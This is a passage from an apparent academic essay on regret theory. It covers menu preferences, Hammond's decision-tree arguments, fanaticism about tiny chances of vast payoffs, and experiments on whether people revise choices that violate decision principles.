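This happens when the second choice matters little compared with the first. When the two matter equally, an opposite motive can become stronger. Switching to the option they rejected brings the person's total closer to what they would have had, which limits how far behind they can fall. So in this model people avoid information mainly when it is worth little, which makes the behaviour easier to defend than it first appears. Avoiding easily obtained information through a long series of choices would be a failure, because the lost payoffs would add up while the pain of looking might come only once.

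Krähmer and Stone also ask what a person should compare themselves with when the rejected path involved further choices. Someone who became a lawyer instead of a consultant has to guess how hard they would have worked as a consultant. If they think they would have worked hard, doing badly as a lawyer will hurt more, so they have more reason to work hard now. Krähmer and Stone require each possible version of the person to make the best choice given correct beliefs about what the other versions would do, and they call the result a regret equilibrium. This rules out comforting false beliefs, such as a lawyer's belief that they would have been a lazy consultant when they would have worked hard. But people never observe what they would have done on the path they rejected, so experience can't correct a wrong guess.

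### Preferring fewer options

A person who expects to feel regret may also want a smaller menu. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, imagines someone booking a restaurant before they know what they will feel like eating. They are equally likely to have either of two tastes. Beef is worth 4 under one and 2 under the other, and chicken is worth 1 and 4. If regret costs K times the shortfall from the best dish on the menu, the restaurants are worth:

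| Menu | Value | Value if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beef only | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 3 − K | 2 |

With both dishes available, the person orders beef and has an even chance of regretting it because chicken would have been better by 2. If K is above 0.5, they would rather have a menu with only chicken, even though they would turn chicken down if beef were available. Because regret counts in proportion to its size, it never affects what they order, only where they choose to eat.

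Sarver shows which preferences over menus fit this account. They must be continuous, complete and transitive, and must satisfy the independence axiom applied to menus. The key further requirement is that adding an option no better than one already on the menu never improves the menu. An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent to such an addition, while a regretful person may dislike it.

In the model in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice* (Irons and Hepburn, 2007), people who feel regret while searching become worse off once the number of options passes a threshold. *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) assumes that people feel no regret about choosing a default option, which makes the default more attractive as the menu grows.

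A smaller menu may not prevent regret, however, because someone who books the beef restaurant and then wants chicken can regret the booking. Sarver adds a penalty for this regret, with strength K₀, to the penalty for regretting the dish, with strength K₁. The person then chooses restaurants as if K were K₁/(1 + K₀). If both strengths are 1, K is 0.5, and the restaurant with both dishes is exactly as good as the one with only chicken. A person may therefore gain more when a restaurant has run out of chicken than when they avoid chicken by booking elsewhere, because they then have no reason to regret the booking.

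Wanting fewer options is reasonable to the extent that having fewer prevents the feeling of regret. A person who feels no regret gets an average of 3 from beef whether or not chicken is on the menu, so they would be wrong to pay to have chicken removed. However, choices between menus don't always show whether a person is avoiding regret or temptation. People on a diet may prefer a restaurant without dessert because they don't want to be tempted, and Sarver proves that if the strength of regret can vary with the state, temptation and regret explain a large class of preferences equally well.

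### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond has used choices in stages to argue for most of expected utility theory at once. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates and adapts an argument he published in 1988. He uses "regrettable consequence" to mean the result of a mistake that the person could have recognised beforehand, not bad luck or a painful feeling. In Savage's story, for example, a man is about to pay $93.85 extra for a car radio when he realises that he wouldn't pay that much if he already owned the car.

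Hammond considers all finite decision trees, which are branching series of choices and chance events. For any two consequences, a person's preferences determine which one, if either, is regrettable. He asks when a person could act in every tree so that they never end up with a regrettable consequence, given what was feasible. They can do so if and only if their preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

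Consider someone who prefers bet X to bet Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. They must choose one when offered all three, and suppose it is X. Now suppose they must first either take Y or go on to a choice between X and Z. All three bets are feasible at the start, so they should end up with X. But if they go on, they will choose Z over X. Similar decision trees rule out choosing Y or Z from the three, so the preferences can't form a circle.

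For the independence axiom, suppose a chance event leads either to a fixed prize or to a choice between two lotteries. A person who reaches the choice can no longer win the fixed prize. If the prize can't affect their choice then, it shouldn't affect which plan they prefer at the start, so mixing both lotteries with the same prize leaves the preference unchanged. The same argument yields the sure-thing principle when the chance event is replaced by one without given probabilities, such as an election.

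Each argument assumes that the later choice depends only on what the person can still get. Hammond makes this assumption by treating every later point as the start of "a fresh 'continuation' decision tree". Someone who still takes C into account after turning it down rejects this assumption. A person with circular preferences can choose X from the three bets and stick to it after Y has gone, by still taking Y into account. Hammond also treats the consequences within each state as lotteries defined only by their odds, so it makes no difference how payoffs from separate draws are paired, though this matters in regret theory.

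The past sometimes matters. A hospital that has held a fair lottery for its only kidney, for example, should not hold another. Hammond can account for such history, and for felt regret, by including them in the description of the consequences. Choosing A after turning down C may then have different consequences from choosing A when C was never available.

Someone who feels no regret can't use that reply, and has to say that a lost option should count even though it changes nothing they can still obtain or experience. That is hard to defend, but accepting Hammond's assumption while still following minimax regret is worse, because they will then pay 1.9 to be held to a choice they could have made for free.

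## A tiny chance of a vast payoff

Some of the principles that Hammond defends are also premises for a conclusion that many people find hard to accept. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) opens with a donor who has $2,000. They can spend it on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. Someone who maximises expected value should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, although they will almost certainly have let a person die for nothing.

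The general claim, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Wilkinson defended this claim in 2022, but in later talks has made a case for aversion to likely regrets, which would avoid fanaticism. In 2026 Wilkinson gave a second motivation for this aversion, alongside the partial concern for what is objectively best, which is that it correctly explains and remedies what is wrong with fanatical verdicts. Only abstracts of these talks are public, and they contain no formulas, so the formulas below are reconstructions.

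### Which kind of regret aversion refuses

Suppose a person can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100,000. The table shows what they should do if payoffs are measured in lives saved, and how large the payoff must be before they gamble.

| Rule | Prize of 100,000 | Gambles if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Gamble | 2 |
| Regret theory, squared differences | Gamble | about 1,000 |
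| Expected value | Sure 1 | 1 million |
| Regret theory, square roots | Sure 1 | about 1 trillion |
| Prefer the act more likely to do better | Sure 1 | never |

Aversion to large regrets makes people favor long shots more than they would if they went by expected value. Passing up the winning ticket has a regret of 99,999, which is almost 10 billion when squared. Even after weighting by probability, that is about 10,000 times the small regret of losing. The working paper *Regret Theory and Risk Attitudes* derives the general prediction that regret-averse people seek risk when the chance of a gain is low. In its experiment, most people were regret averse but did not show the predicted attitudes to risk.

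Aversion to likely regrets isn't enough to avoid fanaticism either, as the square-root row shows. Under regret theory, a person takes a chance p of a prize V over a sure good v if

p · Q(V − v) > (1 − p) · Q(v).

If Q grows without limit, some prize always satisfies this. A person will refuse every prize at long enough odds only if Q has a ceiling. For example, Q(x) = x/(1 + x/1,000) for gains never exceeds 1,000. With this Q, the person keeps the sure 1 whenever the chance of winning is below about one in a thousand, whatever the prize.

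This makes it harder to combine Wilkinson's two motivations. The modest rule that adds a bonus k for being more likely to do better still counts utility differences in full, so it has no ceiling. If k is a tenth of a life, the bonus only raises the prize needed from 1 million lives to 1.1 million. A partial concern for what is objectively best can therefore leave a person just as fanatical as before.

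Wilkinson also mentions a preference for the chosen option to turn out *far* better than the alternatives. If a difference of one life is too small to count as far better, only the gamble can turn out far better, so a person who cares only about this preference takes the gamble. Such a person refuses long shots only when the sure good is large.

### A circle of long shots

Refusing long shots by putting a ceiling on Q leads to circular preferences. Consider three options, where option 2 pays only in cases where option 1 would also have paid:

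| Option | 36% of cases | 24% of cases | 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who prefers whichever act is more likely to do better prefers option 1 to option 0, by 60 per cent to 40. They prefer option 2 to option 1, by 36 per cent to 24; the two options tie in the remaining 40 per cent of cases, where both pay nothing. But they prefer option 0 to option 2, by 64 per cent to 36.

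As the chain continues, each option multiplies the prize by 100 and the chance of winning by 0.6. Each option beats the one before it because it does better in three fifths of the cases where the earlier option pays. Option 27 has about a one-in-a-million chance of paying 10⁵⁴. The person prefers each option to the one before it, yet would rather have the sure 1 than option 27.

Changing the ceiling on Q does not prevent this. At each step the person compares 0.6 · Q(gain) with 0.4 · Q(old prize). If the new prize is much larger than the old one, the gain exceeds the old prize, so the first term is larger for any increasing Q. A higher ceiling only lengthens the circle. With the ceiling of 1,000, the person first prefers option 0 again at option 14.

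*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a longer chain. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

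Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory is reckless, timid or intransitive, all of which are unwelcome. A *reckless* (roughly, fanatical) theory recommends giving up any sure good for a minute chance of a large enough prize. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability. A person with a ceiling on Q avoids recklessness and accepts each of the devil's trades, so their preferences must be intransitive. If each new ticket works only when the previous one would have, someone who prefers the act more likely to do better will want the original ticket back after 693 trades, because the chance of any extra life is then below one half.

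Choosing from all 50,001 tickets at once doesn't necessarily help. The person might pick the ticket most likely to be the best. That is the original, which has a 0.1 per cent chance, and every later ticket has a slightly lower one. But the first trade would have given them a 99.9 per cent chance of living ten times as long.

### What the earlier defence took for granted

Wilkinson used a similar chain in 2022 and granted that someone might resist it by refusing one of the trades. The paper's stronger arguments concern the consequences of refusing, which can include violating the principle that multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change a preference. The rule that considers only which act is more likely to do better satisfies this principle, but a rule with a finite ceiling that still weighs small differences by their size does not. With the ceiling of 1,000, a person who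 prefers a 1 per cent chance of a vast prize to a sure 1 also prefers a sure million to a 49 per cent chance of a prize of any size.

Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that a choice can't affect. Suppose a person who refuses long shots doesn't know how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt. A sure payoff of 1 brings the world's total value up to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by no more than 1. If the uncertainty about Egypt has the right shape and is wide enough, a shortfall that small is so unlikely that the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every level. A person who respects stochastic dominance must then take the long shot, even though neither option affects ancient Egypt.

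In a second version, the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists could still discover much more. The person knows they would refuse the long shot after the research, whatever it revealed, but they must accept it now. Wilkinson found this deeply irrational.

Regret theory escapes both arguments by rejecting stochastic dominance, which Wilkinson's paper assumed along with transitivity and called overwhelmingly plausible. The value of the past adds the same amount to both options in each state, so the differences between them don't change, and the person refuses the long shot both before and after the research. The earlier defence of fanaticism therefore doesn't refute regret aversion, and it depends on principles that the later talks put in doubt.

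Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* turns the idea about Egypt into a principle of separability, on which adding the same third option to two others, state by state, should not change which is better. Separability, stochastic dominance and transitivity together imply fanaticism. But the philosopher Jeffrey Russell showed that fanaticism is inconsistent with separability and stochastic dominance combined.

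The conflict comes from a game that pays 2 with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on. One bet gives a play of the game if a coin lands heads, and another gives a play if the coin lands tails. The two bets have the same odds, so stochastic dominance makes them equally good. Adding the heads bet to each produces two combinations. The first pays double the game's prize on heads and nothing on tails, while the second gives one play of the game whichever way the coin lands. Both have the same chances of paying 4, 8, 16 and so on, but in the remaining half of cases the first pays nothing and the second pays 2. The second combination is therefore better, even though the same bet was added to two equally good bets.

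So nobody can keep separability, stochastic dominance and transitivity together in this general form. (Wilkinson thinks a more careful version of the Egyptology argument survives Russell's objection.) This conflict helps regret theorists, because their opponents must also give up something attractive. But a person with a ceiling on Q gives up both transitivity and stochastic dominance to keep separability, when giving up one principle would have been enough.

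### Better for everyone, worse by the count

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a moral argument for long shots that also tests the concern for what is objectively best. A rescue captain can head for a small island with one person on it, which the captain is certain to reach, or for a large island with four people on it, with a one in three chance of reaching it. Suppose the captain knows the five people's names but not who is on which island, and each is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 3 in 15 chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each a 4 in 15 chance. It seems better to give everyone the greater chance. Since it doesn't matter morally who is on which island, Kowalczyk concludes that the captain should also try for the large island when it is known who is where.

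The same reasoning supports long shots when the numbers are larger. If n people are on the small island, m are on the large one, and the chance of reaching the large one is p, then heading for the large island gives everyone a greater chance whenever p · m exceeds n.

A captain who prefers the act more likely to do better heads for the small island, because that saves more lives two times in three. But each of the five people, applying the same rule to their own survival, would want the captain to head for the large island. Each cares only about living or dying, and when there are only two possible outcomes, regret theory always favours the act more likely to bring the better one. The captain's concern for what is objectively best therefore leads to an act that everyone affected has reason to oppose. This is awkward for Wilkinson, who thinks that concern is most plausible in moral decisions.

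The philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people live only once and don't make enough choices for long shots to pay off. In 2022 Wilkinson replied that this argument is less convincing in morality, where many people's choices together determine how well the world goes.

Suppose ten million donors each choose between saving one life and an independent one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. If they all take the sure thing, they save ten million people. If they all gamble, they save more than that as long as at least two of them win, and the probability of that is about 99.95 per cent. A single person who followed the more-likely-to-do-better rule and chose for the whole group would therefore have everyone gamble. But each donor who follows the same rule alone refuses, because their own gamble will almost certainly fail whatever the others do. Although each donor is trying to do what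 is objectively best, together they almost certainly save fewer people than they would have by gambling.

### What a concern for the objectively best requires

A well-known example from the philosopher Frank Jackson suggests that someone who cares about doing what is objectively best should not always choose the act most likely to be best. A doctor can prescribe a drug that will relieve most of a patient's skin complaint. There are two other drugs, one that would cure the complaint completely and one that would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three.

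Suppose relief is worth 9, a cure 10 and death −1,000, and the doctor thinks one of the risky drugs is 55 per cent likely to be the cure. Someone who prefers whichever act is more likely to do better will prescribe that drug. The modest version of the rule avoids this mistake unless k is enormous, because it also depends on how much worse death is than relief.

A more sensible aim is to fall as little short of the best as possible. If shortfalls count in proportion to their size, this amounts to maximising expected utility, as in the umbrella example, so maximising expected utility is already a way of caring about what is objectively best. That concern supports regret aversion only if there is a further reason to count shortfalls out of proportion to their size.

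Wishing to know more is not a reason to refuse the gamble. The expected shortfall of the best available choice equals the value of learning the true state before choosing. Prescribing the safe drug falls short of a cure by 1, and a free test that identified the cure would raise the value of the choice from 9 to 10. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people would likewise give up almost one life's worth of value to know the result first, because they could then save the one person if the gamble was going to fail. An expected utility maximiser can want that knowledge as much as anyone and still take the gamble without it.

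Wilkinson could answer that the donor is almost sure that the bednets are the better option, whereas the doctor has little idea which drug is the cure. It does seem odd to act against something one is almost sure of. This is the most persuasive part of the case, and it matches the discomfort of having let someone die for nothing.

But if a long shot is at fault because it will probably turn out worse, so is option 2. It has a 36 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people instead of one, and hardly anyone would call it fanatical to take that chance. A one-in-a-million gamble seems wrong because success is so remote, not merely because success is less likely than failure. A ceiling of 1,000 on Q allows for this difference when the sure good is 1, but not when it is a million, because the person then refuses even a 49 per cent chance of saving everyone else.

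In 2022, Wilkinson also gave a reason to distrust the discomfort itself. In studies the paper cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in a million, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat even a 1 per cent chance as zero, the same mistake may partly explain their reluctance to take long shots. Kowalczyk's explanation is more charitable. Suppose an expert reports a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, an average of 1.25 lives. A minute error in the estimate could put the true average anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so a reasonable person should doubt that the gamble beats saving one life for certain. This doubt explains some of the reluctance without any change to the decision rule.

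### Small changes in ordinary chances

Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that real choices are seldom between near-certain failure and a sure good. A vote or a donation slightly changes a probability that is already substantial. For example, a person might have to choose between improving the world by 1 unit for certain and raising the chance of a result worth 1,000 units from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent.

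If the effort makes a difference in just 0.2 per cent of cases, as a vote might, the sure improvement does better in the other 99.8 per cent, and someone who prefers the act more likely to do better chooses the improvement. But suppose the two acts lead to quite different histories, so that in 50.1 per cent of cases the good result occurs only if the person makes the effort, and in the other 49.9 per cent only if they don't. The effort is now more likely to do better, so the same person makes it, although the odds of each result are the same as before. Tarsney, discussing efforts to prevent human extinction, raises the possibility that history is this sensitive to small changes. If it is, regret aversion may not lead people to reject such long shots at all.

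Tarsney also proves that refusing all small shifts of this kind leads to circles, whether or not regret is the reason. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be better and that a surely better outcome is preferable to a surely worse one. A version with three equally likely states shows how it works:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
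| Step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step improves two states by 1 and makes the third worse by 3. Someone who prefers whichever act is more likely to do better takes every step and ends up with a certain 3 instead of a certain 4, without paying a fee.

This helps regret theorists somewhat, since it shows that regret aversion isn't the only source of intransitivity. But the length of the circle matters. Tarsney notes that someone who disregards only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. Nobody could take them through that many steps in practice, whereas the more-likely-to-do-better rule produces a circle in three.

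### Cheaper ways to refuse

People who want to refuse only the most extreme long shots, where they would give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast payoff, can do so without circular preferences. The table compares the main options for bets with finitely many outcomes.

| Approach | Can refuse every prize at long enough odds | Avoids circles | Always prefers better odds | Ignores unaffected events |
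|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utility with a ceiling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tail discounting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regret theory with a ceiling on Q | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A ceiling on utility means that extra lives count for less as the total grows. Suppose the utility of saving x lives is x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. Saving one life has a utility of about 0.01, so a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is worth less than saving one life. Among options 0, 1, 2 and 3, someone with this utility function takes option 2. They refuse option 3, which has a 21.6 per cent chance of saving a million lives, and their preferences don't form a circle.

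The drawback is the dependence on unaffected events that Wilkinson objected to. If ten million other people are safe whatever the person does, and also count towards x, saving one more life adds very little utility. The person should then prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving another ten million, which adds about five times as much expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some such dependence, including tail discounting, which ignores a small proportion of each option's best and worst possible results, except to break ties. Tail discounting also gives full weight to a shift from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent, because neither figure is near the ignored extremes.

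Tarsney prefers to let people have no settled preference between some options. They can then refuse many long shots without a rule that requires them to refuse every one. In the three-step example, they might begin with only one firm preference, for the certain 4 over the certain 3. If they then choose Step 1 and Step 2, they treat each choice as a commitment to rank the new bet at least as high as the old one. This commits them to ranking the Step 2 bet above the certain 3, so they stop there. What they may choose depends on their earlier choices, as it does for people who still count lost options, but they can't end up with a sure loss.

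In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) discuss a stranger who promises a vast reward in return for a person's money. Their "many muggers" reply is consistent with classical decision theory and resembles the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. This reply may help when the probability comes from a stranger's story, but it seems less useful for a lottery with known odds.

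The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests, in response to Beckstead and Thomas, that people may stop using formal decision theory when values become huge. This keeps all the principles for ordinary choices, but someone trading with the devil would still have to decide which ticket to stop at.

A person whose main aim is to refuse minute chances of vast rewards gives up less by adopting incomplete preferences or a high ceiling on utility than by adopting regret aversion. Both let them keep transitivity and take better odds when available. Regret aversion has the advantage that choices don't depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, but a person who adopts it for that reason must also be willing to exchange a guaranteed 4 for a guaranteed 3 in a few steps, or have a ceiling high enough that the exchange takes many more steps.

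## Asking people which should give way

Someone who prefers whichever act is more likely to do better may learn that this rule can lead them from a guaranteed 4 to a guaranteed 3. They might then give up the rule or decide they can live with the result. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, proposes that reaction as the test of rationality. Behaviour is irrational for a person, on this test, if they would want to change it after seeing it analysed, and rational if they would keep it. Gilboa calls this kind of rationality "robustness" in *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*.

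Experiments can then help decide whether the rule or the principle should give way. Savage in effect ran one on himself when he made the Allais choices and then reversed one of them. Other people may reason differently, so experimenters have shown participants the principles alongside their own choices and let them change either.

### Talking people out of their choices

Kenneth MacCrimmon pioneered this kind of experiment in 1968. He gave people decisions designed to produce violations of several principles, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, worry that people in such experiments may change their choices out of embarrassment, because the person explaining the principle is an authority on decisions.

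In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 people Allais's choices, showed them arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their minds, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis. Herweg and colleagues, in a 2024 version of their paper, review several such experiments and report that people often found the argument for an appealing violation more persuasive than the argument for the principle.

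All these arguments concerned particular decisions. A person might accept that the sure-thing principle applies to one pair of lotteries without wanting to follow it everywhere. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate general rules from zero to ten, but not to compare those ratings with their own choices.

### Letting a principle choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck combined the two approaches and paid people according to their answers. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to have a choice determined by the rule or to choose for themselves. Someone who selected transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C would automatically get A instead of C.

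Six of the rules were standard principles, six were their opposites, and six were meaningless. Under one of the opposites, the same two preferences imply that the person prefers C to A. On average, about 85 per cent of people endorsed each principle and about 10 per cent endorsed its opposite. People then made 33 lottery choices that were likely to produce violations. Those who had endorsed a principle were no more likely to follow it. They violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't endorsed it.

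Finally, people saw each conflict between a principle they had endorsed and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do nothing. The last three columns give percentages of the 468 conflicts. A few people did something else.

| Principle | Endorsed by | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
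| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence axiom | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Same choice each time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The result is especially clear for independence of irrelevant alternatives. In one of their examples, a person chooses a 40 per cent chance of $6 over a 20 per cent chance of $10, but takes the $10 lottery when a 20 per cent chance of $7 is also available. The $7 lottery is a decoy, because it is worse than the $10 one. People who had reversed their choices in this way seldom defended the reversal, which supports the view that dominated options shouldn't matter. The result has less bearing on minimax regret, because under that rule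 an added option matters only if it is strictly best in some state, and these lotteries were presented without states.

People changed nothing in more than a third of the conflicts. Some people may just have been tired. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they endorsed more principles and faced more conflicts. The share of conflicts they left alone rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to revise to 65 per cent at the last.

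An online experiment with 500 people is harder to reconcile with the main result. In it, Nielsen and Rehbeck focused on the independence axiom, which 75 per cent of people endorsed, and its opposite, which 25 per cent endorsed. Yet people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in the same share of conflicts.

Participants also took a test of whether they question their first intuitions. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If reflection made people more inclined to follow the axiom, one would expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the axiom less often.

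### Arguments with money at stake

Steven Humphrey and N.-Y. Kruse reused Slovic and Tversky's design in a study published in 2024. They had 147 people make two Allais-type choices for money. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who had respected it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again.

Both arguments persuaded some people. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 switched to respecting it, while 33 of the 87 who had respected it switched to violating it. The number of violators therefore rose only from 60 to 61, but their choices became more one-sided. At first there was no clear tendency towards the Allais pattern over its reverse, in which people take the risky lottery when the alternative is safest. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 showed its reverse.

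Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for the reverse of the Allais pattern. Most people who began with that reverse pattern switched to respecting the principle, but fewer than half of those who began with the Allais pattern did. People seem readier to correct a violation when they have no reason for it. Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse again found in 2025 that people often kept their original choices.

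This supports Allais more than it supports regret theorists. A single numbered ticket decided both lotteries, and the lotteries paid the same on tickets 26 to 100. Regret theory satisfies the sure-thing principle when one draw decides both lotteries, so someone who insisted on the Allais pattern here was not following regret theory.

### Bets that invite regret

Herweg and colleagues designed their experiment around the violations that regret theory does predict. They recruited 349 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn in 2022. For each bet, 237 of them saw which numbers from 1 to 100 brought which payoff, either in a table or in a written list, while the other 112 saw only the odds. The table and the list produced no systematic difference, so the results below combine them.

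The experiment covered stochastic dominance, transitivity, equivalence (in the form that Herweg and colleagues call consistency) and branch independence. Branch independence applies when two bets pay the same amount with the same probability. It requires that replacing this amount with another, in both bets, leave the preference unchanged. One test used these bets:

| Bet | 20% of cases | 30% of cases | 50% of cases |
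|---|---|---|---|
| P | €15 | €15 | €15 |
| Q | €0 | €24 | €15 |
| P* | €0 | €0 | €15 |
| Q* | €0 | €24 | €0 |

P* and Q* come from P and Q by replacing €15 with nothing in half of all cases. The replacement is in the first two columns for P and in the third for Q. A person who squares the differences in euros prefers P to Q, by 45.0 to 24.3, but prefers Q* to P*, by 172.8 to 112.5. Regret theory can violate branch independence in this way and still satisfy the sure-thing principle, which covers only payoffs that the two bets share in the same state.

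The other tests reused familiar designs. L1 and L2, along with a similar pair, tested stochastic dominance. Sets of three bets like the long shot, safer bet and sure sum tested transitivity.

The experiment had three stages. First, people decided whether to have their bets chosen according to each principle. Herweg and colleagues called the principles "choice assistants" and explained them with examples about ice cream. Second, people made 20 choices between two bets, with two opportunities to violate each principle. Third, they saw their decision about each principle together with all the choices it applied to, whether or not these conflicted. A note showed which bet followed from the principle, and they could change any of their decisions. A random draw determined which of all these decisions counted for money.

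Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person endorses the principle in the end and no longer violates it. They call it intentional if the person declines the principle in the end and still violates it. They leave other combinations unclassified, such as when a person endorses transitivity but keeps their cyclic choices. The classification doesn't depend on what people thought of the principle in the first stage.

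| Principle | Endorsed at first | Violated at least once | Intentional | Mistake | Intentional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 34 people | 41 people | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 30 | 11 | 73% |
| Equivalence | 54% | 40% | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 58 | 6 | 91% |

Overall, 167 of the 240 classifiable violations, or nearly 70 per cent, were intentional. Stochastic dominance was the exception, because people who violated it were about as likely to correct themselves as to stand by their choices. More people violated it than any other principle.

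The 1991 experiment on circles did not point them out to participants, so it left open whether people would keep their circles once shown them. The transitivity figures from the present study also help answer this question. In this study, 67 people chose in a circle at least once. After seeing this, 30 kept a circle and declined to endorse transitivity, 11 removed their circles and endorsed it, and the other 26 gave mixed responses.

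Herweg and colleagues also classified people across all four principles. Of the 107 people they could classify, 26 never violated any principle, 26 made only mistakes, and 55 committed only intentional violations. They report the last group as 52 per cent of those classified, but another 130 people fitted none of the three groups, so the 55 are only 23 per cent of everyone who saw the payoffs number by number. About half of the 55 violated just one principle.

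### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the experimenters counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had endorsed a principle and then violated it. Humphrey and Kruse objected that this leaves out people who rejected the principle from the start, even though they may be violating it deliberately. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to people who had endorsed the principle at first, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each principle. It fell to 13 per cent for stochastic dominance and just under half for transitivity and equivalence, but was still 63 per cent for branch independence.

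Showing people the opposite principles may also have raised endorsement. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues suspected that a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one, and that people heard no argument against the sensible one, such as the wish to avoid regret. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposites, and endorsement was much lower than in Ohio for every principle except stochastic dominance. But they also avoided the word "rule", partly because Germans have a reputation for being strict about rules, and changed how they explained most of the principles, so the lower figures can't be attributed to the missing opposites alone.

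The display made a great difference for stochastic dominance. In one pair used by Nielsen and Rehbeck, the first lottery offers an 85 per cent chance of $19, a 5 per cent chance of $16 and a 10 per cent chance of $2. The second offers a 90 per cent chance of $19, a 5 per cent chance of $3 and a 5 per cent chance of $2. The second has better odds, but a person who compares the lotteries line by line may notice only the $16 against the $3 and choose the first. Herweg and colleagues liken such violations to optical illusions and are not surprised that people correct them.

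Their own bets produced the reverse effect. Among the 112 people who saw only the odds, nobody took the worse bet, but 52 per cent of those who saw the payoffs number by number took it at least once. Regret theory predicts this difference, because people can't compare bets state by state without seeing the states. The difference would also appear if the longer display simply hid which bet had better odds.

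For the other three principles, the intentional share among people who saw only the odds was much the same as before, at 83 per cent for transitivity, 71 per cent for equivalence and 87 per cent for branch independence. Circles were more common, at 45 per cent of people compared with 28. Herweg and colleagues take the similar shares as a sign that their main result is robust. The similarity is also a reason to doubt that regret explains the result, since these people could not know which payoffs went together.

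Equivalence is the oddest case. The two choices that test it are identical if the states are ignored. About 27 per cent of people answered differently the second time, and most of those whom Herweg and colleagues could classify kept both answers and declined the principle. It is hard to believe that they had a considered objection to equivalence, and they may just not have cared much which bet they got.

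### How much endorsement proves

Someone who declines a principle, violates it and then changes nothing counts as having violated it intentionally. Counting as mistaken takes more effort, because the person must go back and correct the mistake. Herweg and colleagues reply that people changed their minds about the principle in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes. Those 29 per cent had endorsed the principle and then dropped it, which is good evidence that they rejected it. The other intentional cases are weaker evidence. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a principle and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for them, and someone else may decline a principle because they didn't understand it.

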